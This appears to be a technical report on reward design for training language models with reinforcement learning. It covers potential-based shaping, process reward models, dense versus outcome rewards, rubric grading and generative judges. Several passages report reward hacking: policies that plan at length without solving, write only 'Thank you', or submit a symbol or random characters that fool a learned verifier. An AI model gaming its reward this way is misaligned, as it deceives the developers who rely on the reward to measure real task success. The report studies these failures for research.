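A reward for intermediate steps can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that must pass through several places to reach a goal. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. In a real experiment in 1998, a simulated bicycle that got a reward for driving toward its goal and no penalty for driving away learned to drive in circles around the starting point.

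Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that prevents this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and makes the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the difference

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if they count in full. If the potential rises by 3 with each place closer to the goal, a move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 points in total, the same as without the extra rewards. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra reward depends only on where the attempt starts and ends. If all attempts end at the same potential, the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the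 best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Many step scores fail this test. For example, adding a point for every correct step rewards the policy for writing more steps, whether or not they help solve the problem. A reward equal to the change in the chance of success passes, because the chance of success serves as the potential.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related result for progress measured under another policy, as in Setlur's experiments. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average outcome reward of the policy in training, $\mu$ any fixed policy, and $A^\mu$ the progress that a step makes under $\mu$. Then

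$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h} A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Training cannot change $J(\mu)$, so the policy that collects the most progress also has the best outcomes, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy. Setlur's policies learned only to rephrase the question under this reward.

These results don't address how quickly training finds the best policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial estimate of future reward. Any gain in speed therefore comes from information about the task already in the potential, so an uninformative potential doesn't help, though it does no lasting harm.

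### Is outcome supervision harder in theory?

Researchers long assumed that learning from outcomes requires far more data than learning from step rewards. Jia and colleagues show that this need not be true when the learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in every recorded attempt add up to its known total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating a new policy's performance is at most about

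$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The coverage factor $C$ is large if the new policy often takes actions in situations that are rare in the data. Learning from true step rewards depends on the same factor, so outcome data is no harder to learn from, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can still matter in practice. To keep this bound constant when attempts become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many of them.

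The result is surprising because errors can cancel. A fitted reward that is 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another still gives the right total. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same situation by different routes. If the errors before that point varied from route to route, the errors after it could not cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong.

Written text rarely has this property. When each token is an action, the situation is everything written so far, so two responses share a situation only if they are identical up to that point. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage factor then effectively measures coverage of whole responses, which can be exponentially larger. The theorem therefore applies better to a robot, for which the route to a place may not matter, than to a mathematical proof.

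Learning from outcomes alone poses a further difficulty when a policy collects its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a single set of data could cover the situations that all candidate policies reach. But they also construct a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function. With a reward after each step, the number grows only as $d^2$.

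*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a smaller gap for training a verifier. Labels on all $n$ steps reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $n/\ln n$, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with Jia's theorem, which allows polynomial factors. Neither result includes the work of obtaining the labels. If marking 20 steps takes 20 times as much work as checking one answer, labeling every step still takes about three times as much work in total, even with 6.7 times fewer examples.

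### How policies exploit summed scores

The theory assumes correct step rewards, but a learned reward model makes errors. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) studied what happens when a policy trains on such a model's scores. Its discriminative reward model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, scored each step with a scalar head. The model was good at finding errors, but it also gave high scores to the planning that often comes before a solution.

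In a made-up example, a response has three planning steps and two faulty calculation steps. Standard algorithms credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest of those scores instead.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Credit with sums | +1.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
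| Credit with the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With sums, the policy learns to plan more and calculate less. It can reach a high total by planning at length and never attempting a solution, which is what Cheng and colleagues observed. If $w$ is the lowest-scoring step, PURE sets the credit for step $t$ to

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

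Extra good steps then add nothing to the total. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score keeps any weight, and the sums of the new scores equal $G_t$.

With ordinary sums, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the policy's average benchmark score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for three starting models.

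| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Check of the final answer | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores with the minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on answer checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30 percent as many updates. Adding a few answer checks to the step scores gave the best results. The highest average, 53.3, depends heavily on one small contest set, on which that policy scored 82.5 and the other two trained policies scored 60.0. The three policies were within a point of each other on the remaining four benchmarks. For the other two starting models, the combined reward still led by two to four points with that set excluded. Cheng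 and colleagues report results from each run's best saved checkpoint, so any later decline isn't shown.

The runs with only step scores got worse. In one, the share of correct answers fell sharply at update 270 while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to write nothing, or an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you." The reward model reads from left to right, so it scored the phrase highly before there was any sign that no solution would follow. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

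Using the minimum also gives up part of the original advantage of dense rewards, which was that they could reinforce good steps in a failed response. In the example, the three planning steps get the same penalty as the first faulty calculation, much as they would from an outcome reward. Only the steps after the worst one avoid it. But when the reward model was learned, the policy exploited the rewards for good steps in failed responses.

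Before PURE, DeepSeek had tried process reward models and listed them as an unsuccessful attempt in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning and hard to label, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. It also expected policies to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model would have taken more compute and complicated training. Exploitation remains a concern. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores can be biased and poorly calibrated, and keeps the answer check for that reason. *PRPO* (2026) aligns step scores with the outcome advantage and reports consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics, though the gains depend on the quality of the reward model.

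### Counting the cost

PURE's 70 percent saving is in the number of updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared dense rewards with plain GRPO on equal budgets of generated tokens and of training time. The team did 1,668 training runs on six small models, and some of these runs tested other ways to improve GRPO. For most comparisons, the team wrote down its hypotheses and methods of analysis beforehand.

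The main dense reward came from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The system cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each point, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate. These continuations used 91 percent of all generated tokens, which matches a simple estimate. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the remainders after each cut add up to 2.5 full solutions, so four continuations per cut take about as many tokens as ten solutions. That leaves about one token in eleven for the solutions used in training. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the dense reward made 50.

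After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the dense reward solved 1.5 percentage points more of the test problems than one trained with plain GRPO, but it solved 14.3 points fewer with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points fewer with the same training time. The gap is smaller for equal training time than for equal tokens because the system only generates and scores the continuations, which is faster per token than training on them.

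Singh and colleagues also tried dense rewards that take less compute, including a critic that predicts the chance of success from the policy's hidden states, without needing continuations. One version credits each segment with the change in the prediction, and the other uses the prediction as a baseline for the final reward. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of plain GRPO, in percentage points.

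| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations reduced the loss but did not remove it. The critic came close to plain GRPO, and one version did slightly better with the same number of tokens, but running and refitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter.

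Of these runs, the ones with dense rewards stopped early because they used up their tokens in about a third of the time. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues let four variants train for as long as plain GRPO, with solutions of up to 768 tokens instead of 380. None did better than plain GRPO. The variant with four continuations per cut scored 3.3 points lower, and the one with a single continuation scored 1.1 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. A variant that reused each batch for several updates also scored 1.1 points lower. The variant that trained on the continuations instead of discarding them did worst, scoring 5.2 points lower.

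Even the lead at equal updates was weakly supported, because it was not among the comparisons planned in advance and did not appear in a separate study with a higher learning rate. In that study, the policy did about as well as with plain GRPO when the dense reward had a small weight, but accuracy ended up 12.4 points lower when the weight was large. Inaccurate step scores don't explain the failure, since checks during training showed that the direction of the dense reward's updates still agreed closely with an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. The policy had moved much further from its starting point than in the other runs, which suggests that it over-optimized a reward that was accurate in the short term.

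The same check casts doubt on step rewards computed from the policy's own probabilities, as in SPRO. Singh and colleagues tested one such reward and found that its adjustments within a response were unrelated to the direction that would improve accuracy (cosine of −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not test a separately trained implicit reward model at equal compute, so the result does not apply directly to PRIME.

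Choosing better prompts was a more effective use of compute. When a critic selected problems that the policy had about an even chance of solving, accuracy for the same number of tokens rose by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, but the other four models showed no significant gain on the same mix of problems. The two gains may partly reflect a baseline that learned slowly, because plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

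The study's scope is narrow. Its equal-compute comparisons used models with at most 4 billion parameters and tested dense rewards only on Qwen models. The solutions were short, and a program could check every answer. Most importantly for discriminative reward models, the main dense reward came from sampling, not from a trained reward model. A scalar head avoids the sampling compute that decided most of these comparisons. The critic is closer to a trained reward model, but it was only a simple regression on the policy's hidden states, refitted during training. The study shows that sampling fresh continuations for every solution is a poor use of compute in this setting. It leaves open whether an accurate process reward model, trained once and used for many updates, would do better.

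### Evidence from longer tasks

Agents that act over many turns should gain more from dense rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure game that can also reward intermediate progress. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. The starting policy solved 29 percent of tasks, and the table shows the percentage solved after 3,000 attempts.

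| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (reward only for completing the task) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.9 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 58 | 55 |

With the most frequent rewards, both algorithms did much better than with a single reward at the end. At an intermediate frequency, RLOO still got the full benefit, but PPO did not improve on the starting policy at all, so more frequent rewards are not always better. The results include no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of PPO's drop was due to chance. The game supplied the rewards with almost no computation, so this comparison avoids the main problem with sampled continuations.

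Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments on software projects showed an even larger difference. When the agent got a reward only for passing every test, its success rate went from 4 to 4.2 percent. A reward for the share of tests passed raised it to 22 percent. They call the second reward dense, but it is still one number for the whole attempt, so it distinguishes between failures without showing which actions helped. If an agent succeeds in 4 percent of its attempts at every task, a group of eight attempts contains no success 72 percent of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Partial credit makes many of those groups useful. When language models wrote the tests, success rates reached only 7 to 9 percent, so the quality of the partial credit mattered too.

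Results on long tasks also favor denser rewards. In *HISR* (2026), agents first learned from expert examples. Further training by PPO or GRPO with only an outcome reward improved them little, and sometimes made them worse on VirtualHome, a simulation of household tasks. Methods with dense rewards partly overcame this. *TRACE* (2026) checks the final answer and also assigns credit to each tool call, without step labels or a trained process reward model. Its policies began improving earlier and converged faster than policies trained with the final check alone.

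Not every dense reward is suitable, and the best design depends on the model. *RSPO* (2026) points out that rewards for single turns can speed up training and still conflict with the final outcome. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports one large comparison in which small models gained from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones converged faster with simpler dense rewards.

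### When density pays

A dense reward is worth using if it improves each update by more than it increases the compute required. Singh and colleagues estimated that updates with four continuations per cut were 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO's, but each took about 11 times as many tokens. Sampling continuations is even less attractive on longer tasks, although credit assignment matters most there. Scoring each turn of a 40-turn attempt with one continuation would take about as much generation as 20 further attempts, which the policy could train on instead.

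Dense rewards help most clearly when the environment can give accurate partial credit with almost no extra work and the policy rarely succeeds without it, as in the game and the software projects. On short problems that the policy often solves, outcome rewards already provide a usable signal, and extra rollouts reduce its noise.

A trained discriminative process reward model falls between these cases. Scoring takes little compute, but its training data may be expensive to collect, and its errors become part of the reward. It is most likely to be worthwhile when many training runs can use the same labels and a check of the final outcome limits exploitation of those errors. PURE meets both conditions, since it used existing human labels and worked best with some answer checks, but its efficiency gain has been measured only in training updates.

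## Tasks without a checkable answer

Tasks such as writing an essay or a meal plan have no single correct answer, so the answer checks that stabilized PURE's training can't be used. The policy can learn only from the reward model's scores.

The usual argument for using a generative reward model when answers can't be checked is that it can read criteria written in ordinary language. These criteria depend on the request. For example, a letter of condolence should be warm, and a summary of a contract should be complete. If replies have become too long, a developer can add a sentence to the generative model's instructions, whereas a scalar model would need new preference labels and another training run. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge of this kind. Its weights stay fixed, developers can edit the principles it applies, and the system combines its preferences on the separate criteria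 outside the model.

A related objection is that one number cannot represent quality. Umer, Mohsin and Bilal (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that quality has many dimensions, and that training against a single score can push the policy along whichever dimension affects the score most. Their remedy is a preference model that turns each response into a vector and compares two responses in several subspaces, without writing a judgement. The objection therefore applies to single scores, and a network can output several numbers instead. Rubric methods usually produce one number too, but the developer decides how to combine the scores for individual criteria.

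Scalar models, however, have supplied the reward for such tasks for years. A scalar model reads both the prompt and the response, so it can learn from preference data that condolence letters should be warm, even if nobody writes that rule down. Researchers used scalar models to train summarizers in 2020, and *Open Rubric System* itself describes them as the standard source of reward in training on human preferences.

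Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained policies to reason at length before answering everyday requests, using about 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model from the first Skywork series scored the responses without the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 10.1 on three chat benchmarks before training, 19.4 after imitating examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44.0 after GRPO, when it scored higher than GPT-4o on two of the three. Language models graded these benchmarks, but in a human evaluation on one of them, a policy from the same experiments also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model.

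All of these policies were trained with scalar rewards, so the experiments show that a scalar reward model can produce large gains on open-ended requests, but not that a generative one would have done worse. Which type works better may depend on how much of a response can be checked, and this varies widely among tasks that a simple program cannot grade.

### Free-form answers with a reference

Many exam questions have a definite answer that a program cannot reliably recognize. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3 percent of mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Rules could check 45.4 percent of problems across many subjects. Reference answers to their school mathematics problems averaged 34 to 54 words, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH. They removed the multiple-choice options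 from their second dataset, which contained college exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics.

Their verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and outputs only whether the two answers match. This report calls such a verifier a direct-verdict judge. The reward is either the verdict (1 or 0) or the probability of a positive verdict.

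With a reference answer, this judgement is easy enough that different models mostly agree. Cohen's kappa between the verdicts of Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o was above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for the college subjects. Smaller models were less reliable without training. A policy reached 62.7 percent on mathematics with the 72B model as its verifier, but 58.8 percent with an untrained 7B model. Su and colleagues therefore trained the 7B model on 160,000 verdicts from the larger one. The responses being judged came from a policy during reinforcement learning, so they included the odd formatting and uneven quality that occur in practice.

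The table shows the percentage of questions that a Qwen2.5 7B policy trained with RLOO answered correctly. The rule gave a reward of 1 if the reference text appeared in the response.

| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| 72B verifier, verdict | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7B verifier, verdict | 63.0 | 28.1 |
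| Trained 7B verifier, probability | 62.9 | 30.0 |

Using the probability made no difference in mathematics, where the verifier was probably almost always certain. It helped on the college subjects with two of the three training algorithms tested.

As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the gap between the policy trained with the rule and the one that used the trained verifier widened. The rule-trained policy's scores fell from 58.2 to 51.7 percent in mathematics and from 26.2 to 16.9 percent on the college subjects. With the verifier, scores rose from 63.4 to 65.0 percent in mathematics and from 30.8 to 35.0 percent on the college subjects.

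The rule was a weak baseline because a correct response will rarely repeat a 50-word reference exactly. The verifier was trained on output from Qwen2.5 72B, which also graded the final tests, so shared biases may have given the verifier a slight advantage, though the close agreement with GPT-4o suggests that this effect was small. Su and colleagues did not test a scalar model with the same references, although POLAR shows that a scalar model can use references.

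Judging an answer is much harder when the judge has relevant documents but no reference answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*. An answer that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 seems to match the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948. The paper's judge first decides whether each sentence of an answer agrees with the documents, then reasons about whether the sentence is true.

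Ma and colleagues trained and tested this judge on questions from a search engine, with human labels for each sentence. Its F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.34, where 1 is perfect detection. A model trained to label sentences without the intermediate steps scored 0.32, and one trained only on scores for whole answers scored 0.26. Before its final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scored about 0.015 lower without the written reasoning, so the reasoning helped slightly. All of these judges were poor at finding errors. False sentences were rare in the data, which makes them harder to detect.

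### Grading by a rubric

Most open-ended requests have no single correct answer, but we can often list what a good response should do. A rubric reward gives a response a numerical score based on such a list.

The first step is to write the criteria, usually with a language model because a training set may contain thousands of prompts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends criteria that are objective and cover one aspect each, because undeserved rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than rewards wrongly withheld. In the paper's comparison, criteria written from the request alone sounded more natural, but criteria written by a model that also saw candidate responses were more objective and better overall.

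A judge then grades the response on each criterion, for example with 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Finally, a program multiplies each grade $s_k$ by the criterion's weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k$$

Suppose a landlord asks for a notice of at most 150 words telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The policy writes three versions, and the rubric has four criteria.

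| Criterion | Weight | Notice A | Notice B | Notice C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right day and hours | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has at most 150 words | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to prepare | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is polite and clear | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Reward** | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Notice B is useless because it gives the wrong hours, yet it gets the same reward as notice C, which is correct but too long. Because the grades are summed, good grades on minor criteria can make up for failing the most important one. One solution is to mark the day and hours as essential and give no reward to a response that gets either wrong. The rewards are then 0.9, 0 and 0.6, and the advantages become +1.07, −1.34 and +0.27. Training now makes C slightly more likely, whereas before it discouraged C as strongly as B.

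Two of these criteria do not need a judge's opinion. A program can count the words, and it can check the day and hours once they have been extracted from the text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct value. The model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. The same model judges only vaguer criteria, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference explanation. About 61 percent of the criteria in the model's training data were checkable.

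Their rubrics also have essential criteria, and the reward is zero if a response fails any of these or only partly meets two or more. The grading has to be accurate because one misgraded criterion can reduce the reward to zero. Before training, the grading model graded every criterion correctly for only 52 percent of responses, compared with 87 percent after reinforcement learning on grades from several stronger models.

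Yu and colleagues then used the rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. The comparison runs rewarded only a correct final answer.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubric led by 0.8 to 1.7 points. For each method, the table reports the saved checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. Computing the checkable criteria mattered mainly for unusual responses. When a language model graded everything, accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95 percent, but responses that never stated a final answer got undeserved credit 15.1 percent of the time, up from 11.5 percent.

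The training questions had known answers, and the benchmarks mostly test for definite answers too, so the results support using rubrics alongside answer checks on partly verifiable tasks. They provide little evidence about essays and do not include a comparison with a scalar model.

### Rubrics for software agents

Fixing a software bug has a checkable result, because the tests pass or fail. But an agent can pass them after repeating the same search five times, or fail them because of one slip at the end of careful work. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) uses a rubric to capture these differences in how the agent worked.

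At each turn, the agent proposes several actions. A judge grades each one from 0 to 4 on how well it follows a recommended workflow, how much useful information it will bring, how well it uses what the agent already knows, and whether it avoids errors. The action's score is the average of the four grades, so grades of 4, 3, 2 and 4 give a score of 3.25. The agent carries out the action with the highest score. If the finished attempt passes the tests, it joins a set of 500 attempts that the agent later learns to imitate. The judge's grades are therefore used to select training data, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

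Before this training, the 36-billion-parameter agent solved 28.0 percent of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Imitating attempts selected by the tests alone raised the share to 36.6 percent. The share reached 39.3 percent with the judge choosing among three actions per turn, and 42.6 percent with five. The agent trained with five actions also needed fewer turns, 32.0 on average instead of 35.2. Huang and colleagues kept the number of training attempts equal but not the compute used to collect them, so some of the gain may come from sampling more actions.

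A judge can be useful even if it is worse at the task than the agent. In another experiment, the agent initially fixed 48.0 percent of the bugs, while the judge could fix only 43 percent. Training on attempts selected by the tests alone lowered the agent's rate to 46.8 percent, and adding the judge raised it to 50.6 percent. However, the judge could recognize promising actions much more easily because its prompt included the correct fix, which has no equivalent for an essay.

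### Creative writing and other open preferences

A short story can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be dull. If generative reward models have an advantage on tasks without checkable answers, it should be largest in creative writing.

Bhaskar and colleagues included a creative writing benchmark when they tested scalar rewards. The table shows results for the policies that reasoned before answering. Creative writing scores range from 0 to 100. The chat average can be negative because one of its three benchmarks ranges from −100 to 100.

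| Starting model | Chat, before GRPO | Chat, after | Creative writing, before GRPO | Creative writing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, after imitation | 11.5 | 35.4 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after imitation | 19.4 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after imitation | 18.8 | 34.7 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, after imitation | 21.1 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no imitation | −28.7 | 15.6 | 31.8 | 49.0 |
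| Qwen2.5 7B, no imitation | −20.8 | 29.0 | 36.7 | 54.0 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved every model's chat scores, but its effect on creative writing was less consistent. Both models that skipped imitation gained about 17 points, which must have come from the scalar reward, since they had no examples to copy. But these models started with no chat training, and they ended well below the models that had imitated Gemini. After imitation, the scalar reward raised three models' scores by 5 or 6 points and lowered the fourth's by almost 4. The scalar reward could evidently produce basic competence in creative writing, but it was less reliable at improving a model that already wrote fairly well.

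The choice of scalar model made a large difference. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the first run in the table with two other scalar models of the same size. With Skywork-Reward-V2, the chat average reached 39.0 instead of 35.4 and creative writing stayed about the same at 80.4, but the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.1 before GRPO to 47.7. That score had held steady with the original Skywork model. With ArmoRM, an older model, the chat average reached only 14.8, and creative writing fell from 75.1 to 63.3.

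A good scalar reward model may improve on a bad one by as much as a generative model improves on a scalar one. In Bhaskar's experiments, the policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 9.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained with ArmoRM. In the controlled comparison in *RRC*, for which Wang and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning prompts as Bhaskar, the best generative reward beat the scalar one by 8.1 points on that benchmark. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two papers used different policies and graders. Bhaskar's scalar models also differed in their training data, and the open-ended tests in *RRC* covered chat but not creative writing specifically.

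Direct comparisons between scalar rewards and checklists disagree. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* concludes that checklists work better, while Bhaskar and colleagues report that their scalar-trained policies did substantially better than policies trained with checklist rewards. But the scalar-trained policies had also learned to reason at length before answering, which checklist training usually does not include, so the reward may not explain the difference.

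### What developers report using

Two Chinese developers that published details of their reward systems in 2026 both use generative reward models for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Their choices show that the method works at scale. They are weaker evidence that it trains better policies, because a developer may also choose a generative model to use fewer human labels or to avoid maintaining a separate network.

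*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Programs and test cases provide the reward on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek says it has replaced scalar reward models, which require extensive human annotation, with a generative model that evaluates responses using rubrics. DeepSeek's 2025 judge, DeepSeek-GRM, was a separate model, but in DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to evaluate them.

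DeepSeek gives two reasons for this design: the judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability, and it needs only a small and varied set of human annotations because it can generalize from them. Both are plausible, and the second could justify the design even if the resulting policies were no better. But a model that fails to avoid a flaw when writing a response may also fail to notice it when judging that response.

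The report says that this approach achieves "superior performance", but its account of the method includes no experiment with a scalar model. The released model's benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the reward either. DeepSeek first trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. A high score on a writing test could come from the pretraining data, the experts or the way DeepSeek combined them, as well as from the reward.

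*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reasoning judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and gives a confidence score that the new response is better. The system converts this score into a win rate, which becomes the reward. Each round of training on human preferences uses 512 prompts with eight responses each, so it takes 4,096 comparisons.

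StepFun controls length by subtracting a penalty from the confidence score before converting it to a win rate. If the conversion uses the usual sigmoid function, a score of 1.0 becomes a win rate of 0.73, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces it to 0.62. A long response can still earn a high reward, but only if the judge is confident enough that it is better. A response with invented citations, overconfident claims or an inconsistent choice of language gets no reward, however confident the judge is.

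A separate judge grades research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the "partially satisfied" grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so its system converts the three grades to two before computing the reward. This made training converge faster. Yu and colleagues kept partial credit in their rubrics. Neither paper tests both options on the same task, and the better choice may depend on how consistently a judge can give partial credit.

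The pairwise judge has features of both generative and discriminative reward models. It writes out its reasoning, but StepFun trained it on preference pairs with a loss similar to that of a scalar model. During this training, a second model checks the reasoning and lowers the judge's reward when it reaches a correct preference through faulty logic.

StepFun tested two parts of the system in reinforcement learning. Adding the check on the judge's reasoning improved the policy by 0.5 to 3 percent on every benchmark after 200 training steps, which supports earlier evidence that a judge's reasons, not just its verdicts, affect the policy. In science and mathematics, a language model that compares answers with a reference beat a rule-based checker by 2.0 percent on average over 450 steps, which agrees with Su's results. Neither test included a scalar reward model, since the first compared two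 generative judges and the second compared a generative verifier with a program.

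## Which kind is easier to exploit

When a task has no checkable answer, only the reward model's accuracy keeps a policy from learning to earn high rewards without doing the task. Two studies tested how well reward models resist this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the policy learned to fool a reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, but not one that output only a verdict. In the other, reward models that output only a verdict failed at every size, while policies trained with reasoning reward models appeared to do very well.

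### Answers compared with a reference

Huang and colleagues studied mathematics verifiers, which decide whether a final answer matches a reference answer. Rule-based programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but the three they tested rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct ones, often because of a harmless difference in form, such as 45° instead of π/4. The team therefore built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks the answers that a program rejects. Trained using GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks with the program alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The language model in this hybrid was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with no special training as a verifier.

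The team then fine-tuned that model on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that the program had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognized rose from 49 to 62 percent. But the policy trained with the improved verifier peaked at 55.6, hardly better than with the program alone. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o, which served as an independent oracle, accepted fewer and fewer answers. The policy had stopped solving problems and was submitting either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In its written reasoning about one such answer, the verifier described the symbol as if it contained the reference answer, then concluded that the two matched.

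The hybrid does not protect against this. A worthless answer fails the program's check and always goes to the language model, so the policy only has to fool the language model. The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset and on science questions. After training on the science questions, the policy scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, down slightly from 36.4 percent before.

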